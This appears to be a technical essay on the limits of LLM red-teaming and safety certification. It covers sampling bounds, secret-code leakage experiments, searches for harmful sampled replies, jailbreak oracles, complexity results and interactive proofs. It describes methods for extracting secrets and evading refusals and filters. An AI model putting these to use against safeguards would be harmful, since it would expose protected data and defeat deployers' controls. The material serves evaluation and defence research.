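Testers can say more precisely what a failed search shows if they draw their prompts at random. If each test has probability p of producing harm, the probability that none of n independent tests produces harm is (1 − p)^n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this formula to standard test sets. If the harm rate were one in 1,000, there would be a 73.1% chance that none of the 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set produced harm. Lowering that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, and the largest of the eight sets in the paper has 2,100.

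The formula also gives a 95% upper bound on p after a clean test. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*. After 520 clean prompts, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. After 2,100, it is 0.14%.

To find out what such samples miss in practice, researchers need models whose exploits they already know. Feng and Stiller made some by fine-tuning two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, to memorise invented 16-character codes, then training them to refuse to reveal the codes. Combining two models, three levels of refusal training and eight codes gave 48 targets. For each target, they wrote 4,096 prompts by combining eight options for each of four features, such as the role described and the format requested. The judge searched each reply for the complete code in plain text or one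 common encoding.

Feng and Stiller then ran every prompt on every target with greedy decoding. When they sent the prompts one at a time, 30 of the 48 targets leaked their code in response to at least one prompt. Among those 30, the number of prompts that caused a leak ranged from one to 722.

If a target has only one leaking prompt, a random sample of 256 includes it with probability 256/4096, or 1/16. The sample therefore misses it with probability

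1 − 256/4096 = 0.9375.

When more prompts leak, the search fails only if the sample misses all of them. The table gives the chance of this for several cases and the sample size needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one leak.

| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of a find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.75% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
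| 20 | 27% | 569 |
| 46 | 5.05% | 257 |

The chance that a sample of 256 prompts misses every leak is 41.06%, averaged over the 30 leaking targets. A tester who took one such sample from each target would expect to pass about 12 of the 30 by mistake. About 85% of these expected errors come from the 13 targets with seven or fewer leaking prompts. Refusal training that removes most of a model's leaks can therefore make the remaining ones much harder to find by sampling.

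After 256 clean results (the last row of the table), the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak, or 1.12%. This bound excludes any number of leaking prompts that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. With 47 leaking prompts, a clean sample occurs 4.73% of the time, so 47 and all higher numbers are excluded. With 46, it occurs 5.05% of the time, so 46 remains possible. The method gives a false bound at most one time in 20. This does not mean that the model has a 95% chance of being safe, because that probability also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before the test.

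Feng and Stiller tried a rule that favours prompts resembling those that have already leaked. With 256 prompts per target, it typically found 27.55% of a target's leaking prompts, compared with an average of 6.25% for a random sample. Yet it typically found no leak in 43.33% of the leaking targets, a slightly higher miss rate than random sampling. The rule can't guide the search until a first leak has been found, and that leak is already enough to fail the target.

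If a tester can only send prompts and see whether the target leaks, any fixed testing procedure that is right about every possible target must try all 4,096 prompts before declaring a target safe. A procedure that stopped after 4,095 clean replies would also pass a target that gives the same 4,095 replies but leaks on the one untried prompt.

Trying every prompt in a set gives a certificate for that set only, and 18 of the 48 targets received one. In a separate experiment, Feng and Stiller ran an automated search that wrote its own prompts and received a score for how much of the code each reply contained. On average, the share of codes it had failed to recover fell from 82% after 16 queries to 51% after 256. Of the 30 targets for which they could compare the two experiments, the search failed on 15, and the complete check had found leaking prompts for ten of those. The search also recovered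 a code from one of the 18 targets that had passed the complete check.

### Why batching changed a verdict

Feng and Stiller had also run the complete check with the prompts in batches of eight, a common way to make better use of the hardware. The two runs gave different results on whether a prompt leaked in 342 of 196,608 cases. Most targets kept the same verdict, because they had other leaking prompts or because the same single prompt leaked both times. The target whose code the automated search recovered leaked on exactly one prompt in the batched run and on none when the prompts ran separately, so the batched check found 31 leaking targets and the single-prompt check found 30.

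Batching can change how the hardware rounds its sums. When two candidate tokens have almost the same probability, a small rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The two runs also used different code, so batching may not be the only cause. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because repeating the single-prompt run produced exactly the same outputs.

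The two ways of running the model correspond to different circuits, so a certificate for one does not cover the other. If a company batches requests from different customers, one customer's prompt might affect the reply to another's. The input x in ∀x C(x) = 0 would then have to include the whole batch.

### Attackers do not sample at random

A sampled failure rate is an average over the prompts that the testers might have drawn. An attacker chooses the prompt, so the risk depends on the highest failure rate of any prompt. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a randomly drawn prompt succeeds 0.024% of the time, but an attacker who knows which prompt to use succeeds every time.

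The average does limit attackers whose choices are close enough to the testers'. If an attacker sends no prompt more than c times as often as the testers would, the attacker's success rate per attempt is at most c times the average. With the bound of 0.57% after 520 clean prompts, an attacker with c = 10 succeeds at most 5.7% of the time. At c = 175, the limit is about 100%, so it excludes nothing. An attacker who always sends the same one of 4,096 equally likely prompts has c = 4,096. For prompts of 1,000 tokens, c could be as high as 10^5000.

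In the table of defences, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence in 0% of scenarios, while the search succeeded in 75% on the same tasks.

A sampled rate is still useful for predicting accidents. If customers' ordinary questions resemble the test prompts, the rate estimates how often customers will receive harmful output. It can also show whether a new version of a model does better or worse on the same kind of question, and neither use requires a claim about the worst prompt.

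### Harmful replies behind a refusal

Even for a single prompt, one reply may reveal little about the others the model could have given. Suppose that, with probability 0.7, a model starts to refuse a request and carries on refusing. With probability 0.3 it starts to comply, and 90% of those replies turn out to be harmful. Greedy decoding always gives the refusal, while sampling gives a harmful reply 27% of the time.

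Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured this probability for four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, none of the models gave a harmful reply to any request, so a test of greedy replies alone would have scored them equally. The researchers then built a tree of likely replies to each request, using a method from Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*. The tree follows at most the two most probable tokens at each of eight steps, which gives up to 256 openings. A language model judged each opening, and the total probability of the harmful ones was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for two Qwen models and 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

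These totals are rough. Eight tokens are only the start of a reply, and a model that starts to comply may still refuse later. The tree also leaves out every less likely branch, some of which may be harmful. But the totals do correlate with the share of harmful replies among 100 full samples, scored by a different judge. Kapoor and colleagues compared the two for 540 combinations of request and wording per model and found rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73.

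Across 18 standard jailbreak wordings of the requests, three of the models gave at least one harmful sampled reply to every request tested, and Llama did so for 76.7% of them. The order of the models also changed. On the plain requests, Mistral had by far the highest harmful probability, and the two Qwen models looked almost as safe as Llama. With the most effective wordings, both Qwen models had a harmful probability of about 0.91, higher than Mistral's 0.78. A low harmful probability on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the prompts an attacker would choose.

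*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the search for harmful replies as the *jailbreak oracle problem*. The problem is to decide whether, for a given model, prompt, decoding rule and judge, there is a harmful reply whose probability is above some threshold. The threshold shrinks with the length of the reply, because any particular long text is improbable. If the decoding rule allows ten tokens at each step, there are 10^20 possible replies of 20 tokens. The paper's program, BOA, first draws ten ordinary samples and then explores less likely branches in an order set by a scoring model.

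BOA's search can end in three ways. It may find a harmful reply, which anyone can read. It may search every branch above the threshold without finding one, which shows that no such reply exists within the limits of the search. Or it may run out of time. Lin and colleagues gave BOA ten minutes for each of 128 harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found a harmful reply for 31 prompts and ran out of time on 89. For the other eight, it finished the search and found none.

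Those eight results still depend on the settings. In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues set the threshold at one ten-thousandth of the probability of a typical reply of the same length. When they lowered it by another factor of 10,000, the share of prompts with a harmful reply rose from 24% to 31%. Changing the decoding rule had a larger effect. For 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA found nothing under the model's default rule but found a harmful reply under every alternative they tried.

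The question also concerns the probability of each individual reply, not the total probability of all harmful replies. Suppose a model could give a million different harmful replies to a prompt, each with probability one in ten million. A search for a harmful reply with probability above one in a million would correctly find none, although the model would give a harmful reply 10% of the time.

BOA is a clear improvement on looking at one reply when testing attacks. Lin and colleagues took prompts that an existing attack program had written for the model Qwen 3. Greedy decoding gave harmful replies to 13.28% of them, and BOA found harmful replies to 46.88%. Many attacks that a greedy test would have recorded as failures could have worked on a deployed model that samples.

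Lin and colleagues describe BOA as a tool for finding faults, not for proving safety. They are less careful when they call latent adversarial training effective. This defence trains a model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its internal activations. BOA found no harmful replies under the default decoding rule, and under a looser one it found them for only 2.34% of prompts. But BOA searches over replies to given prompts and does not write new ones, so this result doesn't show how the defence would hold up against an attacker who reworded the prompts. Nasr and colleagues broke several defences that had started with scores just as low.

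### What each view can claim

The evidence fits the view that the gap between red-teaming and certification lies in the quantifiers. One exploit was enough to refute a defence, while hundreds of failed attempts left the question open. But none of this depends on certification being coNP-complete. Feng and Stiller's domain poses no computational difficulty because it has only 4,096 prompts, and anyone can check them all. A sample of 256 prompts misses leaks there because the replies to some prompts need not reveal anything about the others. The coNP result concerns certifiers who have the full description of the model and could reason about it without running every prompt. These experiments did not test any such certifier.

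They also don't support the picture of red-teaming as a long game. The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study learned from one attempt to the next, but each attempt started afresh with a single piece of text, so however much they adapted, they were looking for one text a that works. Lin and colleagues likewise restrict BOA to single-turn exchanges. Longer conversations would probably make a clean test weaker evidence, since even a small risk per turn adds up, as in the multi-turn certificates. Undecidability played no part either, because the leaks that a sample would miss were in a finite list and every reply had a maximum length.

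The guarantees for the 18 targets that passed a complete check and for the plan-then-execute defences did not rely on trained weights being easy to analyse. The first came from keeping the list of prompts short, and the second from keeping untrusted text away from the agent's decisions. This limits how far either example supports doubts that trained networks are worst cases.

A failed search is most useful if only affordable attacks count. It can then support the claim that attackers with certain skills, knowledge and budget rarely succeed, provided that the red team's efforts match theirs. Most of the 12 defences had passed tests that fell well short of this standard. Even the 800-attempt search would have found no attack in nine scenarios that competitors for a $20,000 prize fund could break, so anyone making a claim about affordable attacks should report what the testers spent and knew.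 No amount of testing can support such a claim if the attacker holds the key to a backdoor that testing cannot find.

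## Whether the complexity class predicts the effort

A developer can't tell from the label "coNP-complete" how much work it will take to certify a particular model. The label means that the hardest networks to certify are as hard as the hardest problems in coNP. To predict the work for one network, we would also have to know how long the hardest instances take and whether this network resembles them. Theorists have only conjectures about how long they take, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the most widely used.

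### Proofs and assumptions

The completeness results are theorems, but their implications for running time depend on the classes being different, which nobody has proved. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on the blog Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, Lance Fortnow calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof by a person or a machine.

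The table lists four statements from strongest to weakest. Each implies the ones below it, and all four are open as of early December 2026.

| Statement | What it would mean for red-teaming |
|---|---|
| The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | No polynomial-time method can always design a safe defence when one exists, even with a machine that finds exploits instantly |
| NP ≠ coNP | Some safe networks have no short certificate |
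| P ≠ NP | No polynomial-time method finds an exploit in every vulnerable network |
| P ≠ PSPACE | No polynomial-time method decides who wins every long game |

If P = PSPACE, then P = NP, because NP lies between them. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, because a polynomial-time algorithm can reverse its answer. If NP = coNP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to NP. A proof that the hierarchy does not collapse, or that NP ≠ coNP, would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. A proof that P ≠ PSPACE would not, since long games could be hard even if P = NP. Of these four assumptions, P ≠ PSPACE is the weakest, and it is enough for a PSPACE-completeness result to show that a problem has no efficient general method.

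Some problems provably need exponential time. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is larger than P. PSPACE lies between the two, so at least one of P ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXP must be true, but neither has been proved.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP might change little in practice. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while solvers still handle the problems people care about. P ≠ NP would rule out an algorithm that takes n^100 steps, which is polynomial but would need 10^300 steps for a formula with 1,000 variables. It would allow one that takes 2^√n steps, which is not polynomial but would need only about three billion steps for the same formula, and a computer can do that in seconds.

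### The exponential time hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the *exponential time hypothesis* (ETH): there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT on n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. ETH would rule out a running time of 2^√n, or any other whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Combined with reductions, it implies concrete lower bounds for hundreds of other problems.

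The evidence for ETH was thinner than the evidence for P ≠ NP. Bill Gasarch compared the two in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!*, a two-year-old draft he published on the blog Computational Complexity in 2026. People had failed to find fast algorithms in both cases. For P ≠ NP, there was also a theorem that a polynomial algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. Gasarch found this a more compelling reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists, and ETH had no comparable theorem.

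On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm found by one of its models that refutes ETH. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time on a formula with n variables, m clauses and at most k literals per clause as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n),

for every fixed k. The O in each exponent hides a constant factor. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Anthropic published a second refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core a Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, although OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound. By late November there was a simpler refutation too, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

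One version of OpenAI's algorithm changes a formula until it splits into separate pieces. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains this with an example equivalent to (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃), which has five satisfying assignments. The clauses share x₂, so we can't count the satisfying assignments for each clause separately and multiply the counts. The algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is an adjustable number. It writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, multiplies the two polynomials, and adds up the results over all eight assignments to get 5 − 2T.

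At T = 0 the total is the count we want. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the formula splits and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total is linear in T with slope −2, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5. For a large formula the line becomes a complicated curve, and it is hard to find enough values of T at which the formula nearly splits and to compute the rates of change there efficiently.

### How far the new algorithm reaches

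The exponent in the new bound is n times log log n / √log n, a factor that shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10^100 variables. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, the bound would beat trying all 2^n assignments only above about 10^126 variables. They also traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, it guarantees no improvement on 2^n unless the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

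Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined what the algorithm does rather than what its proof guarantees. On every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, it tries all the assignments. Other algorithms may have lower thresholds. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) is about improvements to one of them.

Better constants would not make the bound useful for exploit searches, because it depends on the number of variables, and translating a network into a 3-SAT formula creates a variable for every gate. The model with eight billion weights has about 10^13 gates per token. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the bound for a single output token would be about 2^(6 × 10^12) steps, whereas trying every 1,000-token prompt takes about 2^17,000 runs of the model. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem,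 where the new algorithm gives no improvement because the reduction to 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The result does not give a subexponential algorithm for QBF either, because the number of satisfying assignments does not determine whether a formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Over the variables x and y, the formulas (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) and x each have two satisfying assignments. But with the prefix ∀x∃y the first is true and the second is false, because no value of y satisfies it when x = 0. The algorithm can speed up the last block of moves if that block is existential, by trying every setting of the earlier variables and running the algorithm on the formula that remains. If half the variables belong to earlier blocks, the exponent falls from n to roughly n/2 for astronomically large n, so the running time is still exponential.

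*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) mentions a separate conjecture that, for some positive c, no randomised algorithm solves QBFs of length L in 2^(L/(log L)^c) steps. The new algorithms do not solve QBFs, so they do not refute this conjecture.

### Which lower bounds survive

Every completeness result in the earlier sections still holds, because a reduction does not depend on how long either problem takes to solve. Lower bounds based on ETH are no longer supported. One is Feng and Stiller's Proposition 7. Another is Froese, Grillo and colleagues' conclusion that simple enumeration is close to the best way to certify a ReLU network with few inputs, though their W[ℓ−1]-hardness theorem still holds because it is proved by a reduction. Fortnow notes that the unsupported bounds may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences.

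Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a conjecture Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. The *satisfiability hypothesis*, or SH, says that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) steps for formulas of length L written as clauses joined by "and". The new algorithms are consistent with SH because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n^c for every c < 1.

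Many old lower bounds provably survive under SH in a slightly weaker form. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into an instance of size about (n + m)^b. Under SH, no algorithm solves the target problem in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps on instances of size N. The network built earlier from clauses has n inputs and m + 1 ReLUs, so b = 1. If SH is true, then no algorithm running in 2^(N^0.99) steps can decide, for every network with N inputs and ReLUs combined, whether an exploit exists. Under ETH, the bound would be 2^(cN).

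SH has the same weakness as ETH, since the main reason to believe either is that nobody has found a faster algorithm. Brunner and colleagues already list weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails. Gasarch's post also reports that Anthropic had refuted two other standard conjectures in the same month, one about finding three numbers that sum to zero and one about shortest paths in a graph. Bounds that need no conjecture exist mainly for restricted kinds of computation. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) gives one such bound and argues that the October refutations make bounds of this kind more important.

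### SAT and QBF solvers

Practical SAT solvers use a different method called *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values this forces, and repeats until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it adds a clause that prevents the same combination of guesses. Suppose a formula contains (¬x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ ¬y), and the solver guesses x = 1. The first clause forces y = 1 and the second forces y = 0, so the solver adds the clause ¬x. If the formula has 1,000 other variables, the added clause excludes 2^1001 assignments.

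In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted ETH "will never beat CDCL". The size thresholds make that easy to believe. CDCL has no comparable worst-case guarantee, but it solves many formulas with more than a million variables from chip design and software checking.

CDCL solvers can also fail on small formulas. One such formula states that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing a hole, using 420 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole. The formula is plainly unsatisfiable, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning CDCL relies on needs exponentially many steps to show this for formulas of this type. Factoring large numbers is a different sort of exception. Its yes-or-no version lies in both NP and coNP, so most theorists doubt that it is NP-complete.

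QBF solvers usually manage much smaller formulas than SAT solvers. A SAT solver can stop at the first satisfying assignment, while a QBF solver has to account for every reply the other player could make. The prefix also limits the order in which many QBF solvers can guess values, which matters because much of CDCL's strength comes from choosing the most useful variable next. This gap fits the ranking of the classes, but difficulty varies at least as much within one class. The questions in the 2026 network verification competition were all of the coNP type, yet the 3-SAT networks were much easier for the winner than the small vision transformers.

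For QBF too, theorists can construct formulas that defeat particular methods. *The QBF Gallery 2026* (2026) cites work by Agnes Schleitzer and Olaf Beyersdorff on families of formulas that are hard for QBF resolution, which extends the reasoning in CDCL to quantifiers.

### Proposing defences and collecting attacks

Many QBF solvers handle an ∃∀ formula by *counterexample-guided* solving, which uses a SAT solver on a series of simpler problems. For a formula meaning "some defence d is safe against every attack a", the QBF solver repeatedly proposes a defence, looks for an attack that beats it, and adds a rule that future proposals must withstand that attack.

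Suppose a harmful request can appear in English or another language, encoded or in plain text, and with or without role-play, which gives eight prompts. The developer can afford two of four filters:

- A recognises the request in any text that is not encoded.
- B blocks encoded text.
- C blocks languages other than English.
- D blocks role-play.

| Round | Proposed filters | Attack that gets through | New rule |
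|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C and D | English, plain text, no role-play | A must be on |
| 2 | A and C | English, encoded, no role-play | B must be on |
| 3 | A and B | None | |

There are six pairs of filters and eight prompts, but two attacks were enough to eliminate the five unsafe pairs. In the third round, the solver had to show that none of the eight prompts gets past A and B, which is an ordinary certification problem. If the developer could use only one filter, blocking the same two attacks would still require both A and B, which would prove that no single filter is enough.

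The solver never proposes the same defence twice, so the loop must end, but it may take as many rounds as there are defences. The number of rounds depends on how many defences each attack eliminates. In the earlier example of a filter that blocks only one of about a million phrasings, the solver might propose blocking phrasing 1 and find that phrasing 2 gets through, then propose blocking phrasing 2 and find that phrasing 3 gets through. No setting blocks both 2 and 3, so these two attacks are enough to show that every setting fails.

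Now suppose the developer chooses a 20-bit password and the attacker, who has seen it, gets in by typing it. As before, there are about a million defences and a million attacks, and every defence fails. But each attack beats only one password, so the loop needs 2^20 rounds. Both questions have the form ∃d∀a and the same number of bits, yet the previous one takes two rounds and this one takes more than a million. A solver that can represent an attack as a rule, in this case "type the password", needs only one round.

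Adversarial training resembles this loop. The developer attacks the current model, adjusts its weights to resist the attacks found, and attacks it again. But each adjustment only lowers the average error on those attacks, so the model can again become vulnerable to an attack it used to resist. The attacks also usually come from heuristic searches, so training normally stops when a search fails or the budget runs out, not when somebody has ruled out all attacks. Failing to produce a safe model also does not prove that no safe weights exist.

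Exact counterexample-guided solving would avoid these problems, but it doesn't scale to a language model. Each new rule has to express how the model would respond to one attack under every possible defence, which takes another copy of the model's circuit. For the model with eight billion weights and replies of 100 tokens, a thousand attacks would produce a formula with about 10^18 gates. Solvers can use the method when the defence is a small component, such as the choice of filters above, and when another program can check the attacks.

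### Why attacks succeed on an NP-hard problem

Even if finding exploits is NP-hard, attackers can still find many of them. Marro and Lombardi tested heuristic attacks on small image classifiers, for which an exact solver can find the smallest change to an image that alters the classifier's answer. Any successful change is at least as large as the smallest one, so an attack can overestimate the minimum size but never underestimate it. The best result from a pool of seven attacks overestimated the minimum size by 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

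If the exact distance is 0.100, the pool would typically find a change of about 0.102 to 0.105. Its failure to find an attack would mislead a tester only if the attacker's limit fell between the exact distance and the change the pool finds. Salman and colleagues had found a much wider gap between the changes that let attacks succeed and the changes they could certify as harmless. If attacks are also nearly as accurate on those networks, most of that gap comes from the certification method. But the exact measurements cover only networks small enough for the solver, and a small average error doesn't rule out large errors on particular inputs.

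These attacks benefit from feedback that the hard instances do not provide. An image classifier's scores change gradually with the pixels, so an attacker can see which small changes bring the classifier closer to changing its answer. The network built from clauses outputs 0 until every clause is true. If only one assignment makes it output 1, its outputs don't show whether a failed attempt was nearly right. An attacker who can inspect the network's weights learns more, but still has to solve the formula.

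The number of exploits also affects the effort. When a reasonable share of inputs work, an attacker doesn't need a clever algorithm. On the leakiest of Feng and Stiller's targets, random guessing would find a leak after about six attempts on average. Attackers do better than random guessing because they know what has worked on similar models.

NP-hardness would rule out only a method that works on every vulnerable network, and an attacker doesn't need one. They can give up on a difficult request and try another, or move to a different model, and they may need to succeed only once. A developer who wants a certificate can't choose the easy cases this way.

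Attacks on text are less reliable than those on small image classifiers, and the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study missed several scenarios that people broke. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to a prompt and measure how the scores change. An attacker who sees only the replies often gets only a refusal. A near miss in text may therefore look the same as a hopeless attempt, as it does in the networks built from formulas.

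## Whether a certificate must be short and fixed in advance

Unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short certificate that a reader can check alone, but developers can replace this written proof with a live cross-examination. Choosing a safe defence is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the developer must settle it before any attack arrives. Developers can instead use a defence that inspects each input or output while the model runs.

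### Questioning a prover

In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited power. The verifier chooses its questions partly at random and does not trust the answers. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) states two requirements. *Completeness* means that if the claim is true, an honest prover always convinces the verifier. *Soundness* means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover sends. An ordinary certificate is the special case with a single message and no chance of error.

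In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that IP, the class of problems with interactive proofs, equals PSPACE. He built on a protocol by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The theorem applies to the claim that a network has no exploit and to the claim that an attacker has no winning strategy in a long conversation, even though a written proof of the second claim might be exponentially long.

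### The sum-check protocol

The protocol of Lund and colleagues, called *sum-check*, replaces logic with arithmetic. Suppose the exploits of a tiny network are the satisfying assignments of (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y. There are none, and the prover wants to show this. In the translation, a ∧ b becomes ab, ¬a becomes 1 − a, and a ∨ b becomes a + b − ab, so the formula becomes

P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

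When x and y are bits, P is 1 if they satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. The sum of P over the four assignments is therefore the number of exploits, and the prover claims it is 0. Both sides calculate modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Modulo 101, for example, −20 and 81 are the same number.

1. The prover sends P(x, 0) + P(x, 1) as a polynomial in x, which is x − x². The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claimed total of 0.
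2. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5. Since 5 − 25 = −20, the prover now has to show that P(5, 0) + P(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends P(5, y), which is −20 + 36y − 16y². Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are −20 and 0, which add up to −20 as required.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives −56. The verifier calculates P(5, 3) = (−7)(−4)(−2) = −56 from the formula and accepts.

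If the clause ¬y is removed, the assignment x = 0, y = 1 satisfies the remaining formula, so the true total is 1. A dishonest prover who still claims 0 cannot send the correct first polynomial, 1 − x², because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. Suppose the prover sends x − x² again. This agrees with the correct polynomial only at x = 1, so a verifier who picks x = 5 gets −20 instead of −24. The prover then needs a polynomial in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to −20. It might send −20 + 20y instead of the correct −20 + 16y. At y = 3 the prover's polynomial gives 40, but the verifier calculates P(5, 3) = 28 and rejects. This prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks x = 1 or y = 0, which happens just under 2% of the time.

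The verifier's numbers must be unpredictable, because a prover who knew that x would be 1 could cheat without being caught. The prime must also be large. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d values, so in each round a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection is at most d divided by the prime. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, the protocol takes 1,000 rounds, with polynomials of degree at most 4,000. If the prime is above 2^1000, a nonzero number of satisfying assignments cannot be a multiple of the prime and be mistaken for 0. The chance that a lie succeeds is then below 10^−294, and the verifier receives at most about half a gigabyte of data.

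Quantifiers have a similar translation. The statement ∀x F(x) becomes F(0) × F(1), and ∃x F(x) becomes F(0) + F(1) − F(0)F(1). The earlier formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) requires x and y to differ. With the prefix ∀x∃y, the inner quantifier gives 1 − x + x², which is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the product is 1 and the statement is true. With the prefix ∃y∀x, the inner quantifier gives y(1 − y), which is 0 at both y = 0 and y = 1, so the statement is false.

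Each quantifier can double a polynomial's degree, so after 40 of them the degree could be about a trillion. *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to prevent this. Since x² = x when x is 0 or 1, the prover can replace x² with x, which turns 1 − x + x² into 1. The verifier checks this replacement at a random point too.

### What the proof costs

A prover that follows the textbook protocol goes through every assignment, about a trillion of them for 40 variables, even when a solver could refute the formula immediately. A more efficient prover can avoid this for some formulas, but probably not for all. If a polynomial-time prover existed for every unsatisfiable formula, the verifier could run the prover's program itself and solve satisfiability quickly with coin tosses, which most theorists believe is impossible. An interactive proof could therefore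 help a developer with a data centre convince a regulator with a laptop, but the developer would still have to find out whether the model is safe.

This division of labour can still be valuable because ordinary proofs of unsatisfiability can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and in extreme cases hundreds of terabytes, according to Czerner and colleagues. Couillard and colleagues wrote a prover based on binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of Boolean functions. On standard QBF benchmarks, it was competitive with leading solvers. The verifier's running time was negligible, and the probability of error was at most 10^−10. Czerner and colleagues later built an interactive version of the Davis–Putnam procedure, a 1960 method for refuting formulas. Interaction slowed the prover by a nearly constant factor and made the verifier several orders of magnitude faster. But modern solvers are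 several orders of magnitude faster than Davis–Putnam, and the technique does not extend to them.

For a language model, even the verifier's share of the work is large. The model with eight billion weights uses roughly 10^13 gates per output token, and each gate becomes a variable that takes one round. With 1,000-token prompts there could be up to 2^17,000 exploits, so a prime guaranteed to exceed that number has about 17,000 bits. If the prover sent just one number of that size per round, the verifier would receive about 20 petabytes for a single output token.

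The verifier also needs an explicit description of the model. In the last step of the example, it calculated P(5, 3) from the formula. It could not have obtained this value by prompting the model, because each bit of a prompt must be 0 or 1. PSPACE contains every problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently, so IP does too. But *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed a black box such that, if all parties may query it, some problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently have no interactive proof. The proof of IP = PSPACE depends on access to the internal details of the computation, so a regulator who can only send prompts cannot use it.

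### Debate between two AI systems

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a related method for judging AI output that people cannot easily check themselves. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and chooses a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The judge doesn't need to flip coins, because each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

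If an efficient program replaces the human judge and both debaters play perfectly, a debate with polynomially many statements can settle any question in PSPACE. The proof takes only a few lines, because a QBF already describes a debate between an existential and a universal player.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting primes, and the same method could count the random seeds that make a model produce harmful output. Suppose a reply uses 200 random bits. One debater, the proposer, states how many of the 2^200 seeds are bad and how many of those are in each half of the list. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the other debater, the critic, points to that half. The proposer then splits it in the same way. After 200 rounds they disagree about a single seed, and the judge runs the model once with that seed.

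Irving and colleagues tested a small version with handwritten digits. Their judge was a network that identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. In the debate, two programs took turns revealing six pixels. One argued for the correct digit, and the other argued for a wrong digit that it had to name in advance. The judge chose the correct digit for 88.9% of images. This fell to 74.4% when the second program did not have to name its digit in advance.

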